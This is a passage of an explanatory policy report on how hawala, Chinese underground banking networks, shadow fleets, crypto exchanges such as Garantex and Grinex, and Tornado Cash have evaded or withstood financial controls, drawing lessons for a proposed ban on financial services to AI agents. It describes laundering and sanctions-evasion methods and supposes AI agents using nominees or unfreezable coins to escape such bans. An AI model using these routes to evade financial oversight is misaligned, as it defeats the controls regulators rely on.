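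A firm that credits AI agents with computing time or a platform balance resembles Knoxville Iron in ways that would help enforcement. It has an address, it keeps a record of what it owes, and, like a stablecoin issuer, it can refuse to redeem. A service ban could cover its credits, and inspectors could check its accounts. But complaints would help inspectors much less than they did under the truck laws, which offered workers something better than scrip. An agent has no standing to complain, and would gain nothing from a ban that took its credits away. A developer who owns the balance might sue if the firm refused to honour it, but would be unlikely to object to the agent using it. Requiring redemption in cash, as Tennessee did, would make matters worse, because the agent could spend the money anywhere. Inspectors would have to rely mostly on the firm's own records and on any competitor or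 employee willing to report it.

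## How does hawala move value, and has regulating it worked?

Hawala is an informal way of sending money that works through debts between many brokers, who often also run a shop or a travel agency. A customer pays a broker in one country, a second broker pays the recipient in another, and the first broker then owes the second. There is no central company to regulate, whereas an inspector enforcing the truck laws had one company to deal with.

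Hawala is relevant to bans on AI agents because it moves value without any payment that a bank would see, and because its brokers give one another credit without relying on courts, as agents that can't sue would have to.

### One transfer in two sets of books

As El-Qorchi explains in *Hawala* (2002), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, the sender gets a code that the recipient uses to collect the money. Suppose Imran, a driver in Dubai, wants to send $1,000 to his mother in Peshawar, Pakistan. He gives a Dubai broker, Karim, $1,010 in cash, including a $10 fee. Karim gives him a code, then sends the code and the amount to Yusuf, a broker in Peshawar. Imran phones his mother with the code, and she gives it to Yusuf, who pays her $1,000 worth of rupees from his own till, perhaps the same day.

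Karim now has Imran's cash and owes Yusuf $1,000. A week later, a merchant in Peshawar pays Yusuf $606 to send $600 to his son, a student in Dubai. Karim pays the son, which reduces Karim's debt to $400. Karim buys $400 worth of phone parts and ships them to Yusuf, who sells them at cost. The table counts everything in dollars and ignores shipping.

| Event | Karim's cash, compared with the start | Yusuf's cash, compared with the start | Karim owes Yusuf |
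|---|---|---|---|
| Imran pays Karim | +$1,010 | $0 | $0 |
| Yusuf pays Imran's mother | +$1,010 | −$1,000 | $1,000 |
| The merchant pays Yusuf, and Karim pays the son | +$410 | −$394 | $400 |
| Karim ships the parts, and Yusuf sells them | +$10 | +$6 | $0 |

Each broker ends up with the fee he charged. Two families have received money from abroad, but only phone parts have crossed the border. If Karim had settled in cash or by bank transfer, money would have crossed the border, but only later. The $400 would not have matched either customer's transfer.

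The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering. FATF's *The Role of Hawala and Other Similar Service Providers in Money Laundering* (2013) distinguishes hawala from other money transfer businesses by its settlement outside the banks. Brokers settle through trade, in cash, or by letting transfers in opposite directions cancel out over a long period. Moonstone's *Underground banking becomes ‘money laundering as a service’*, an account of a newer FATF report, adds cryptocurrency to the list. It also says that investigators have trouble "following the money" because there may be no movement of money that corresponds to the transfer.

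### Why brokers keep their word

Once Yusuf has paid Imran's mother, Karim could keep the $1,000. Yusuf may have no contract, and if hawala is illegal where he lives, he can hardly go to court. But he can stop dealing with Karim, who would then lose the profit on their future transfers.

Economists express this as a condition on the size of the debt. Let v be the profit Karim makes in each period from staying in business with Yusuf. Let δ be the weight he puts on the next period, so that a dollar of profit next month is worth δ dollars to him today. The following month's profit is worth δ²v, the one after that δ³v, and the whole series adds up to δv/(1 − δ). Karim therefore does better by honouring a debt D if

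D ≤ δv/(1 − δ)

If Karim makes $100 a month from dealing with Yusuf and δ is 0.99, the limit is 0.99 × 100 ÷ 0.01, or $9,900. A debt of $1,000 is safe, but if Yusuf let it grow to $15,000, Karim would gain by keeping the money and closing the account. A cautious broker would ask for settlement well before the debt reached the limit.

The weight δ reflects both a broker's patience and the chance that the broker will still be in business to collect future profits. Suppose the police start closing 1% of brokers each month. Then δ falls to 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, and the debt that Yusuf can safely allow falls by about half, to about $4,925. A 5% monthly risk of closure cuts it to about $1,580. These figures are calculations, not evidence, but they suggest that enforcement can restrict hawala even if it catches few people. Brokers could respond by settling more often, which would cost them more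 and give investigators more settlements to look for.

The condition also assumes that Karim can't replace Yusuf. If he could find another partner in Peshawar next week, losing Yusuf would do him very little harm. So the threat works much better if the other brokers hear about the default and refuse to deal with him too.

The economic historian Avner Greif used letters that had survived in a Cairo synagogue to study this kind of punishment among the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They relied on agents overseas to sell their goods, and an agent could easily have kept the proceeds. In the 1050s, for example, a merchant accused Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, of embezzling his money, and traders as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with Abun.

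Greif argues that even a merchant in Sicily who had lost nothing had a self-interested reason to join the boycott. An agent whom nobody else will hire has little future business to lose, so he is more tempted to cheat, and a merchant would have to pay him more than an agent with a good reputation to keep him honest.

If Karim has ten partners and makes $100 a month from each, a boycott by all of them would cost him $1,000 a month, and the limit on his total debts would rise to $99,000. He could then owe Yusuf $30,000 for a while, as long as his total debts stayed within that limit. The limit applies to the total because a broker who has decided to cheat might as well cheat everyone.

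The historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in 2012 that the letters contain few clear cases of group punishment and that the Maghribi traders often used courts. Greif rejects their reading. The dispute matters more for medieval history than for hawala in countries that ban it, where brokers give credit even though no court will help them.

A boycott works only if people know whom they are boycotting. Brokers often come from the same family, town or ethnic group, and prison gangs likewise hold a whole group responsible for a member's debt. A boycott would be much less of a threat to a software agent that could return under a new name.

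### What feeds hawala

Exchange controls are probably the strongest encouragement to use hawala. Suppose the official rate is 100 rupees to the dollar, but people who can't buy dollars officially will pay 110. Imran's mother would get 100,000 rupees for his $1,000 through a bank and close to 110,000 through a broker, so hawala would be the better choice even if the bank charged no fee. Yusuf can pay the better rate because he has customers in Peshawar who will buy the dollars Karim has collected in Dubai.

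High bank fees matter most for small transfers. A flat $20 fee takes a tenth of a $200 payment, which is a lot for a migrant worker who sends money every month. According to the rulebook of the Central Bank of the UAE, hawala also does well where migrants share a language and trust one another, and in regions where war or economic crisis has left weak banks or none.

Other customers want secrecy. *Hawala & Alternative Remittance Systems*, a U.S. Treasury page, points out that the features that attract lawful customers also attract people moving illicit funds.

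The World Bank and IMF's *Informal Funds Transfer Systems* (2003) concluded that hawala would continue as long as customers had practical reasons to use it, so governments would need better banks and economic policies as well as rules for brokers. This seems right for remittances, but it doesn't address customers who use hawala to hide money, since a better bank would be no use to them.

### India's ban

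India made unauthorised dealing in foreign currency a crime in 1973. A law that took effect in 2000 replaced most of the criminal penalties with fines, but hawala has remained illegal. It continued despite the ban because brokers supplied gold smugglers with the dollars they needed to pay their suppliers and offered families a better exchange rate than the official one.

In the early 1990s, India devalued the rupee, let the market set the exchange rate and allowed people to import gold legally. Recorded remittances rose from about $2 billion in 1990–91 to more than $12 billion in 1996–97, according to the Reserve Bank of India. More Indians were working abroad, and some were earning much more than before, so not all of the increase was money diverted from hawala brokers. The better official exchange rate can explain at least part of the increase, but the ban on hawala can't, because it was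 in force both before and after the reforms.

Pakistan's experience is more favourable to enforcement. Its recorded remittances rose from about $1.1 billion in the year to June 2001 to about $4.2 billion two years later. During those two years, governments around the world began looking for terrorist money, and Pakistanis abroad had reason to prefer documented transfers. The gap between the official and street exchange rates also narrowed, and Pakistan began to turn its money changers into licensed companies. Fear of prosecution probably helped, but these last two changes also made the legal route more attractive.

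A ban also gives brokers a reason to keep as few records as possible, and it puts Imran's remittance in the same legal category as a payment for drugs. According to Moonstone, FATF advises against treating all users as criminals, because indiscriminate enforcement can push lawful customers into channels that are even harder to trace.

### Registration in the Gulf

On October 31, 2001, after the September 11 attacks, FATF issued recommendations on terrorist financing, including one that countries should license or register informal money transfer businesses. The United Arab Emirates was one of the first countries to try this with hawala brokers. Its central bank introduced voluntary registration in 2002. Brokers who registered received a certificate and had to give the central bank information about transfers, including suspicious ones. The country later made registration compulsory.

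Registration gives investigators names, addresses and ledgers, which India's ban does not. A broker like Karim benefits too, because he can advertise, open a bank account and take a customer to court. Registration works less well for a broker whose customers are paying for secrecy, because he would lose their business if he kept proper records.

It is hard to say how well the scheme has worked, because the number of certificates shows only how many brokers registered, and nobody knows how many did not. FATF placed the country under increased monitoring from 2022 to 2024 for weaknesses that went well beyond hawala, so registering the brokers had not solved its broader problem with illicit money.

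The World Bank and IMF recommended that brokers register and keep adequate records in countries with working banks, but thought that anything beyond basic registration might not be feasible in countries at war. Supervisors then have to read the records, and in its 2013 report FATF was more concerned about their lack of resources and commitment than about the settlement methods that hide individual transfers. Britain's truck laws had a similar weakness in supervision.

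Cryptocurrency businesses are a more recent comparison. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF publishes targeted update on implementation of the FATF standards* (2026), countries that license these businesses had made progress with licensing and enforcement, while countries that prohibit them had made no progress in penalising those operating illegally. This finding covers what governments did, not how much illicit money moved, so it doesn't prove that licensing works better. It does suggest that governments often pass a ban and then put little effort into enforcing it.

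### The freezing of al-Barakaat

On November 7, 2001, the United States froze the assets of al-Barakaat, Somalia's largest remittance company, accusing it of financing al-Qaeda. The company had offices in dozens of countries and also ran telephone services. Agents raided its American offices, and other governments and the United Nations also imposed freezes.

The freeze shut down Al-Barakaat's remittance network almost at once. But many Somali families depended on money from relatives abroad, because the country had been without a functioning central government since 1991 and had no working banking system. The freeze also blocked money that customers had already paid in. Some families had to wait or go without until relatives found another company, and in the following years a competitor, Dahabshiil, took over much of the business.

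The evidence against al-Barakaat turned out to be weak. In 2004, the staff of the 9/11 Commission, the official U.S. inquiry into the attacks, reviewed the case and found that FBI agents had interviewed the company's founder and had full access to its financial records in the Emirates, but could not substantiate any link to terrorism. The U.S. Treasury had begun removing people and businesses connected with al-Barakaat from its list in August 2002. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the European Union's freeze on the assets of a Swedish al-Barakaat foundation, because the EU had never told the foundation what the evidence was or let it respond. The UN took several more years to remove the last of its al-Barakaat listings.

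Al-Barakaat was easy to freeze because it was the most formal part of an informal system. It had offices, bank accounts and central records, whereas two shopkeepers with a notebook each would have had almost nothing to freeze. The company's records also allowed the FBI to find that the accusation was unsupported.

Banks can have a similar effect without any government order. In 2013 Barclays tried to close the account of Dahabshiil, by then a regulated company, because the bank thought money transfer firms were too risky. Dahabshiil won a temporary injunction, and the two sides later settled. Nukta's *FATF warns hawala and underground banking are fueling global money laundering* reports FATF's concern that closures like this push legitimate customers, and some licensed transfer companies, towards informal channels. A broker has much less reason to register if a bank may close his account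 anyway.

### Chinese underground banking

The same method now works on a much larger scale between China, Mexico and the United States. In an advisory to banks, FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, attributes the rise of Chinese money laundering networks partly to two sets of currency rules. Since 2010, Mexico has limited how much cash in US dollars its banks may accept, generally to $4,000 a month from an individual, which made it harder for drug cartels to deposit their American earnings at home. China lets a citizen change only about $50,000 worth of renminbi a year into other currencies, and it tightened its controls in 2016, but many Chinese citizens wanted more dollars than they could legally buy.

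Suppose a cartel has $200,000 in cash in Los Angeles, and a businessman in Shanghai wants the same amount for a house in California. The cartel gives the cash to the network's member in Los Angeles. Another member, in Mexico, almost immediately pays the cartel pesos worth $197,000. The businessman transfers renminbi worth $220,000 to a third member's account in China, and the member in Los Angeles makes the $200,000 available to him. The network then sells the renminbi for pesos to an importer in Mexico who has to pay Chinese suppliers, and can use those pesos to pay the cartel in the next round.

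The network has made $23,000 without moving any dollars, pesos or renminbi across a border. The amounts are invented, but the steps and the difference in fees come from FinCEN. The networks can charge cartels less than other money launderers do because they earn most of their revenue from Chinese customers.

Each country's rule therefore helped people evade the other's. Mexico's limit made Mexican banks less useful to the cartels, as intended, but it also gave the cartels a reason to find a partner, and China's controls had created partners willing to pay well for dollars. The U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026) says professional launderers such as these networks make crime more lucrative through their expertise and economies of scale.

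American law already requires businesses that transmit money to register with FinCEN. The networks don't register, and they seem to have little reason to, because their customers pay to stay out of the records. FinCEN says the networks depend on trust rather than a hierarchy and compartmentalise their operations. Arresting one member may therefore reveal little about the rest.

The networks' weakest point is the cash, because someone has to get it into an American bank before the businessman can buy his house. The networks recruit people, often Chinese students whose visas limit the work they can do, to open accounts and deposit it. Some of the students may not realise they are breaking the law. The bank can't tell whose money it is by checking a student's passport, and it would have the same problem with an AI agent's nominee.

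Banks do notice suspicious activity, however. FinCEN's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks* identifies 137,153 reports filed between 2020 and 2024 that might involve such networks, covering about $312 billion of suspicious activity. Banks and credit unions filed 85% of them. A third of the reports mentioned cash deposits, and more than 20,000 referred to people who said they were Chinese students.

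The $312 billion is the total value of transactions in the banks' suspicious activity reports, not an estimate of how much the networks laundered. The reports record suspicions that may never be proven, and they can include attempted payments, money going both in and out, and legal transactions by the same customer. The total also leaves out whatever the banks missed. The median report covered about $86,000 and the average about $2.3 million, so a small number of very large reports account for much of the total.

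FinCEN's advisory gave banks a code to include in new reports. FinCEN's *Treasury Convenes Financial Institutions and Law Enforcement* says banks and other firms had since filed more than 500 reports with the code, describing about $7.1 billion of suspected transactions between December 2018 and November 2025. The reports show that banks can spot the activity when they know what to look for, but not that it has declined.

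In September 2026, FATF (2026) published a survey of hawala and underground banking, with evidence from more than 50 jurisdictions. More than 80% of respondents named these systems among the main channels for professional money laundering. One network processed about €500 million in eight months. Nearly 70% of respondents reported the use of new technology, such as encrypted messages for instructions and stablecoins for settling debts between brokers. According to Moonstone, some also reported AI tools that route funds, manage the accounts of recruited depositors and make transactions look legitimate.

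Nukta reports FATF's finding that criminal misuse is widespread whether or not a country legally recognises these systems. This suggests that neither a ban nor a register can be expected to keep criminals out. The finding doesn't show which works better, because FATF says detection problems make it impossible to measure reliably how common the activity is or to compare regions.

Chinese customers can also use cryptocurrency to move money out of the country, although China bans that too. International Business Times' *China's Crypto Ban Pushed $104 Billion in Stablecoin Payments Outside Regulated Firms* (2026) reports an estimate by Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, that users in mainland China moved $104 billion in stablecoins directly between personal wallets. No exchange was involved to check who they were, so American and European companies that receive such payments have to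 establish for themselves who owns the wallet and where the money came from.

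## What have financial sanctions stopped, and what got through?

Financial sanctions are the closest existing law to a service ban on AI agents. They require banks, exchanges and other firms to refuse to deal with a named party or risk a large fine. Enforcers don't have to catch that party, which may be in Moscow or Tehran. An agent with no known developer would be out of reach in much the same way. But many sanctions targets are states or have a state behind them, so they can afford workarounds that would use up an agent's $40,000 wallet.

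### Blocking and the 50% rule

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, keeps a list of blocked persons. An American bank that holds a listed person's money must freeze it and report it to OFAC within ten business days. The listed person still owns the money but can't use it without a licence from OFAC. OFAC can fine a firm even if it didn't know it was dealing with a listed person, so firms buy screening software and turn away customers who merely look suspicious.

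A person on a sanctions list can try to avoid it by holding money through a company that isn't listed. Since 2008, OFAC has therefore treated a company as blocked if a blocked person owns at least half of it. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property* (2014) extended the rule to combined stakes. In one of OFAC's examples, a company is blocked because two blocked persons own 25% each.

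The rule also applies to chains of companies. Suppose a blocked person owns 50% of company A, which owns 50% of company B. He indirectly owns only a quarter of B, but B is blocked too, because A itself counts as a blocked person. If he cut his stake in A to 49%, and no other blocked person held shares, the rule would no longer block either company.

A bank can apply the 50% rule with a share register and some arithmetic. But the rule measures ownership, and a person can keep control of a company with 49% of the shares, or with none if a relative holds them on their behalf. OFAC has since issued guidance on sham transactions. According to Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*, the rule is now a minimum, and firms must look "beyond legal formalities to underlying practical and economic realities".

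Davis Polk's *OFAC guidance sham transactions erodes fifty percent rule ownership* connects the guidance to Heritage Trust, a Delaware trust that OFAC treated as blocked because a blocked person could direct it, although he owned less than half. The trust held over $1 billion connected with the Russian politician Suleiman Kerimov. In 2025 OFAC fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco investment firm, about $216 million for managing money for Kerimov on instructions from his nephew.

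A service ban on AI agents would need a control test from the start, because an ownership test would never catch an agent that can't hold title to shares. Share registers don't record who or what makes a company's decisions. The GVA case shows that a control test can work against a nominee, but in that case OFAC started with a known billionaire.

### Why foreign banks comply

OFAC's blocking rules mainly bind Americans and payments that pass through the United States. A company in Shenzhen that sells machine parts to Russia for yuan may fall outside these rules. Secondary sanctions address this by threatening foreign companies and banks themselves. The usual threat to a foreign bank is the loss of the correspondent accounts it keeps at American banks to make payments in dollars.

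FinCEN has a similar power. Its *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Transactions Involving Ten Mexican Gambling Establishments* (2025) would stop American banks from keeping a correspondent account for any foreign bank that used the account to process payments for the ten businesses. A Mexican bank could still serve them in pesos, but it would have to keep their payments out of its dollar account.

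The threat works if the bank has more to lose than to gain. Let f be what it earns in a year from the forbidden customers, L what it would lose if the Treasury cut it off, and p the chance of that happening in a year. The bank does better to refuse the customers if

p × L > f

A large bank that earns $2 million from Russian customers, and would lose $500 million if caught, should refuse them once the chance of being caught exceeds 0.4%. A small provincial bank that earns the same amount from them but has only $1 million to lose has no financial reason to refuse, even if it is certain to be caught.

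On December 22, 2023, President Biden signed an order that let the Treasury cut off foreign banks for significant transactions involving Russia's military industry, whether or not the bank knew what it was handling. Banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates began to delay or reject Russian payments. China's exports to Russia were about 16% lower in March 2024 than a year earlier, and about 13% lower in April, according to Chinese customs data. Turkey's exports to Russia fell by about a third in the first quarter. The Treasury had not yet cut off any foreign bank under the order.

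The banks probably don't account for the whole fall, since China's exports to Russia had been unusually high in the spring of 2023. But customers were complaining about rejected payments as exports fell, and the Bank of Russia named payment difficulties among the reasons for lower imports.

Trade then adapted largely as we would expect from the inequality. Russian importers turned to small regional banks with little dollar business, and to agents who, for a commission, paid Chinese suppliers on their behalf. Russia also legalised cryptocurrency in foreign trade from September 2024. China's exports to Russia were about 4% higher in 2024 than in 2023.

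### A higher price is not a stop

Russia paid more for those goods. Researchers at the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that between 2021 and 2024, the average price of Chinese goods under Western export controls rose by 87% for buyers in Russia and by 9% for buyers elsewhere. On those averages, a fixed budget bought Russia about 42% less than it would have if its prices had risen as they did elsewhere. Some of the difference may reflect a change in what Russia bought, because customs categories are broad.

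Raising the price prevents a purchase only if the buyer won't pay it. An army that needs chips for missiles will pay a great deal, while a shop selling washing machines may give up. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that in the first ten months of 2023, Russia's imports of goods found in its weapons were only about 10% below their level before the controls. An AI agent that has to cover its server bill from small profits is more like the shop, so a service ban that raised its costs might stop it, though a developer with a profitable agent could pay more.

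### Third countries and shell companies

Many of the controlled goods reached Russia through its neighbours. Economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development found that European exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose sharply after February 2022, particularly for goods that sellers could no longer send to Russia. The extra trade replaced only a small part of the direct trade that had stopped, though even a small volume can be enough to supply chips.

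Iran has used third countries for longer, and for money as well as goods. Newsroom America's *Treasury's FinCEN Flags Nearly $15 Billion in Potential Iranian Shadow Banking* (2026) reports that FinCEN identified $14.7 billion of suspicious activity between January 2025 and August 2026 that might be linked to Iran. The most common route, which carried about $2.6 billion, ran from banks in mainland China to banks in the United Arab Emirates. FinCEN was also concerned about companies registered in the Marshall Islands and the British Virgin Islands, usually at addresses linked to corporate registries.

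This total, like FinCEN's for Chinese networks, covers suspected cases, not proven ones. The methods changed little through 2026, which suggests they still worked.

*US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks* (Shalal, 2026) reports that the Treasury announced new sanctions on November 23, alongside these figures. The U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran's Global Shadow Banking Networks* puts the total at over two dozen exchange houses, front companies and key people. Setting up a front company costs far less than the investigation needed to expose one.

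### The shadow fleet

Oil is harder to hide than money, and the record of oil sanctions is clearer. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the country's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to less than half a million at the lowest point, by most estimates. By 2024 they were back to around 1.5 million. Nearly all of this oil went to China at a discount, on old tankers whose owners were obscure and whose past movements were often concealed. These ships and a larger group that carries Russian oil are known as the "shadow fleet".

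Russia's fleet grew in response to a restriction much like a service ban. From December 2022, insurers and shipping companies from the G7 countries and the European Union could handle Russian crude bound for other countries only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. The cap was meant to reduce Russia's earnings while keeping the oil on the market, so that world prices didn't jump. Russia and its traders bought old tankers and insured them elsewhere, which left fewer cargoes subject to the cap.

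Russia's oil and gas revenue fell from 11.6 trillion roubles in 2022 to 8.8 trillion in 2023, then recovered to 11.1 trillion in 2024. Oil prices and the exchange rate account for part of both changes. Economists disagree about how much of Russia's early losses came from the price cap and how much from Europe's ban on Russian crude, which forced Russia to ship the oil much farther.

Governments then began to list individual ships. The United States blocked 183 vessels, mostly tankers, on January 10, 2025, and the EU had listed 557 vessels by that October. A few days before the American action, Shandong Port Group, which runs ports that receive much of China's discounted crude, told its terminals to turn away tankers already on the American list. The company risked losing far more than those ships' fees if it accepted them. Some listed tankers sat idle for months, though others went to new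 ports or transferred their cargo to unlisted ships.

### The seizure of Garantex

Garantex was a cryptocurrency exchange registered in Estonia and run mainly from Moscow. OFAC sanctioned it in April 2022, after tracing over $100 million in payments to criminals and illegal online markets. It kept operating for almost three more years. American prosecutors later said that it changed its wallet addresses daily so that other exchanges would not recognise them, and that it had handled at least $96 billion since 2019.

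A sanctions listing alone didn't close Garantex because the exchange had little need of American firms. In March 2025 the United States and several European countries seized its equipment. Willkie (2025), a law firm, gives the American account, in which the authorities seized the exchange's web domain and froze more than $26 million in cryptocurrency on March 6. The next day the Justice Department unsealed charges against two executives, and Indian police reportedly arrested one of them, Aleksej Besciokov, soon afterwards. *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia* (2026), from PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute, adds that the authorities seized the exchange's servers.

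The freeze was possible because much of Garantex's money was in Tether's stablecoin, USDT. Unlike bitcoin, USDT runs on a program that Tether controls, which includes a list of frozen addresses. Once Tether adds an address to the list, no one can move the coins there, even with the right key. Garantex said that Tether had frozen wallets worth more than 2.5 billion roubles, about $28 million. The exchange stopped all withdrawals the same day.

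A freeze like this would also work against an AI agent that holds its own keys, since the issuer needs only the address, not the agent's name or location. But the money must still be at that address when the issuer acts. The $26 million frozen was tiny compared with the $96 billion that had passed through the exchange, although an exchange's turnover is always much larger than its balance. The agent could also hold bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze it.

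The United States has since made the power to freeze compulsory through a 2025 law, which requires licensed American stablecoin issuers to be technically able to block a transfer when legally required. U.S. Treasury's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a rule proposed in April, sets out the sanctions compliance programmes they would have to run.

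### Grinex and the rouble token

Garantex's owners had prepared a replacement exchange, Grinex, which was registered in Kyrgyzstan a few months before the seizure and took over Garantex's customers and much of its business. The Hacker News' *$13.74M Hack Shuts Down Sanctioned Grinex* (2026) reports that, according to the Treasury and two blockchain analysis firms, Grinex relied on a new stablecoin called A7A5. Customers whose money was stuck at Garantex received A7A5 at Grinex instead.

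A7A5 is a stablecoin worth one rouble, issued by the Kyrgyz company Old Vector against deposits in a Kyrgyz bank. It belongs to a payment network called A7. Ilan Shor, a Moldovan businessman convicted of fraud, set up A7 with the Russian state bank PSB in late 2024, after the order of December 2023 had made ordinary payments difficult. Whale Alert's *Russia's ruble-pegged A7A5 stablecoin sees volume collapse after exchange infrastructure disruption* (2026) describes the token as built without a freeze function. That may matter less than who issues it, since Old Vector was unlikely to freeze anything at the US government's request.

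The United States took about five months to sanction Grinex, the successor to Garantex. Digital Policy Alert's *Department of the Treasury imposed sanctions on Garantex, Grinex* dates the Grinex listing to August 14, 2025. OFAC relisted Garantex the same day and added Old Vector and several A7 companies. Britain followed within a week, and in October the EU banned all transactions in A7A5. In May 2026 Britain sanctioned more exchanges, including Rapira, which is registered in Georgia and had exchanged over $72 million in cryptocurrency with Grinex.

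Regulators have tried to shorten this delay. The United States had already cut off the Cambodian payments company Huione Group. FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group, a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026) proposed extending the measure to another company, H-Pay, and to any "successor entity". Banks would then not have to wait for each new company to be listed, but they would have to work out for themselves which companies were successors.

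Grinex closed in April 2026, but no government took credit. Meduza's *Russia-linked crypto exchange involved in sanctions evasion suspends operations after hack* (2026) reports that thieves took more than 1 billion roubles, about $13 million, from its users' wallets. Grinex blamed the intelligence services of hostile states, but The Moscow Times' *Russia-Linked Crypto Exchange Grinex Says Lost Over $13Mln in Cyberattack* (2026) reports that it offered no evidence.

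Activity in A7A5 then collapsed. 24 Канал's *Санкційна петля затягнулася* (2026) reported in July that trading was down 96% and credited sanctions. Two weeks later, the head of PSB boasted that the token had turned over almost $140 billion. Both accounts can be right, because the bank's figure is a running total since the launch and would stay high even if nobody used A7A5 again. Staunstrup (2026), in *Rysslands hemliga betalsystem omsätter mer än Swish, trots sanktionerna*, mistakenly concluded that they couldn't both be right.

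Smart, Curtis and Gorbach (2026), in *What the A7A5 stablecoin did after Grinex collapsed*, found that four wallets, including one belonging to the Grinex thief, held about 99% of the supply, worth $470 million in all. Most transfers went back and forth between the operators' own addresses, and only about $6 million a month appeared to come from genuine users. PSB claims that 90% of the flow goes to Asia, but these users were mostly active during the day in Moscow. Smart, Curtis and Gorbach work for Crystal Intelligence, which sells tools for tracing such tokens, but the ledger is public, so others can check the concentration of the supply.

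The figures for A7 and its token are far apart partly because they count different things.

| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Almost $140 billion | A7A5 turnover from launch to August 2026 | PSB |
| At least $179.1 billion | A7A5 transactions, February 2025 to June 2026 | FinCEN |
| About $6 million a month | A7A5 transfers that look genuine, summer 2026 | Smart and colleagues |
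| $91.5 billion | All payments through the A7 network, as of January 2026 | A7 |
| More than $17 billion | Payments through A7's sub-agents, January 2025 to June 2026 | FinCEN |

EconoTimes' *Russian Officials Join Supervisory Council of A7 Payment Network* (2026) gives the two totals for A7A5. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026) gives the figures for the whole network. A7 says its payments equalled about 13% of Russia's foreign trade in 2025. But A7 has an obvious interest in seeming indispensable, and FinCEN's investigators, who covered a longer period, traced less than a fifth of that amount through the sub-agents.

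The effect of sanctions on A7A5 is hard to separate from that of the theft. The timing suggests the theft had the larger effect. But Grinex was one of the few places where anyone could exchange the token for roubles, and sanctions had probably discouraged others from offering the service. Without sanctions, the loss of one mid-sized exchange might have done A7A5 little harm.

The token also still depends on the dollar, because its remaining users convert A7A5 into USDT, a dollar-pegged stablecoin, and then cash out at large exchanges. RUSI's *Episode 4*, a podcast from a British defence institute, describes A7A5 as a bridge from roubles to USDT. Tether, which issues USDT, can freeze those coins. An AI agent that accepted an obscure token would face the same problem when its hosting company wanted dollars.

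The payment network appears to have outlasted the token's decline. The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor's Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026) describes its sub-agents as companies in other countries that use false trade documents to make sanctioned payments look like ordinary purchases. One sub-agent received almost $140 million while working with people in Iran's shadow fleet. This is an old method that uses shell companies and bank accounts, so it doesn't need a blockchain.

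On October 1, 2026, OFAC listed the whole A7 network as a transnational criminal organisation, and FinCEN proposed banning fund transfers involving the network's sub-agents. Later that month, Russian officials joined A7's supervisory council. But РБК's *В ЦБ оценили целесообразность допуска стейблкоина А7А5 к торгам в России* (2026) reports that on November 30 the Bank of Russia saw no need yet to open the A7A5 token to ordinary investors, though it didn't rule this out.

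PISM judges the results of crypto sanctions to be "moderate": better against centralised businesses, and poor where no company or person runs the service.

### Tornado Cash, which nobody owned

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users pay coins into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a different address. The program can check that a withdrawal matches an earlier deposit without revealing which one. Some people use it for ordinary privacy, since their Ethereum payments are otherwise public. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the power to change or stop the main programs.

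OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022. It said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers, but the $7 billion was roughly everything that had passed through, lawful or not. Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) explains that the sanctions barred Americans from any dealings with the service and also covered certain wallet addresses and the website. Six users sued, lost in a Texas district court in 2023, and appealed.

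On November 26, 2024, the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled for the users in Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury. OFAC's powers come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024), the court reasoned that the unchangeable programs aren't property because no one can own them or exclude others from using them. The court also rejected the Treasury's argument that the programs were contracts or services. It acknowledged that criminals would benefit, but left it to Congress to update the law.

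Levin, McDonald and colleagues call the Fifth Circuit's Tornado Cash decision significant in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on March 21, 2025, and a month later the district court barred the Treasury from enforcing the old listing.

BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that the backers of many decentralised networks keep some control over them, so the ruling probably wouldn't protect those networks. Most AI agents are closer to those networks than to Tornado Cash, because someone can still switch them off. The court's reasoning about programs that no one can own also doesn't prevent an agent's coins from being blocked, because coins can be owned.

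The decision also depended on the wording of one law. A legislature could forbid firms to deal with accounts for which no identified person is responsible, whether or not the software is anyone's property. Sanctions lists would be a poor model for such a rule because they are built around persons and their property, and an agent that is not a person and has no known owner would not fit on one. The non-recognition rules in Idaho and Utah, if anything, make that mismatch permanent.

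Prosecutors could still pursue the people who built the service. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but couldn't agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges.

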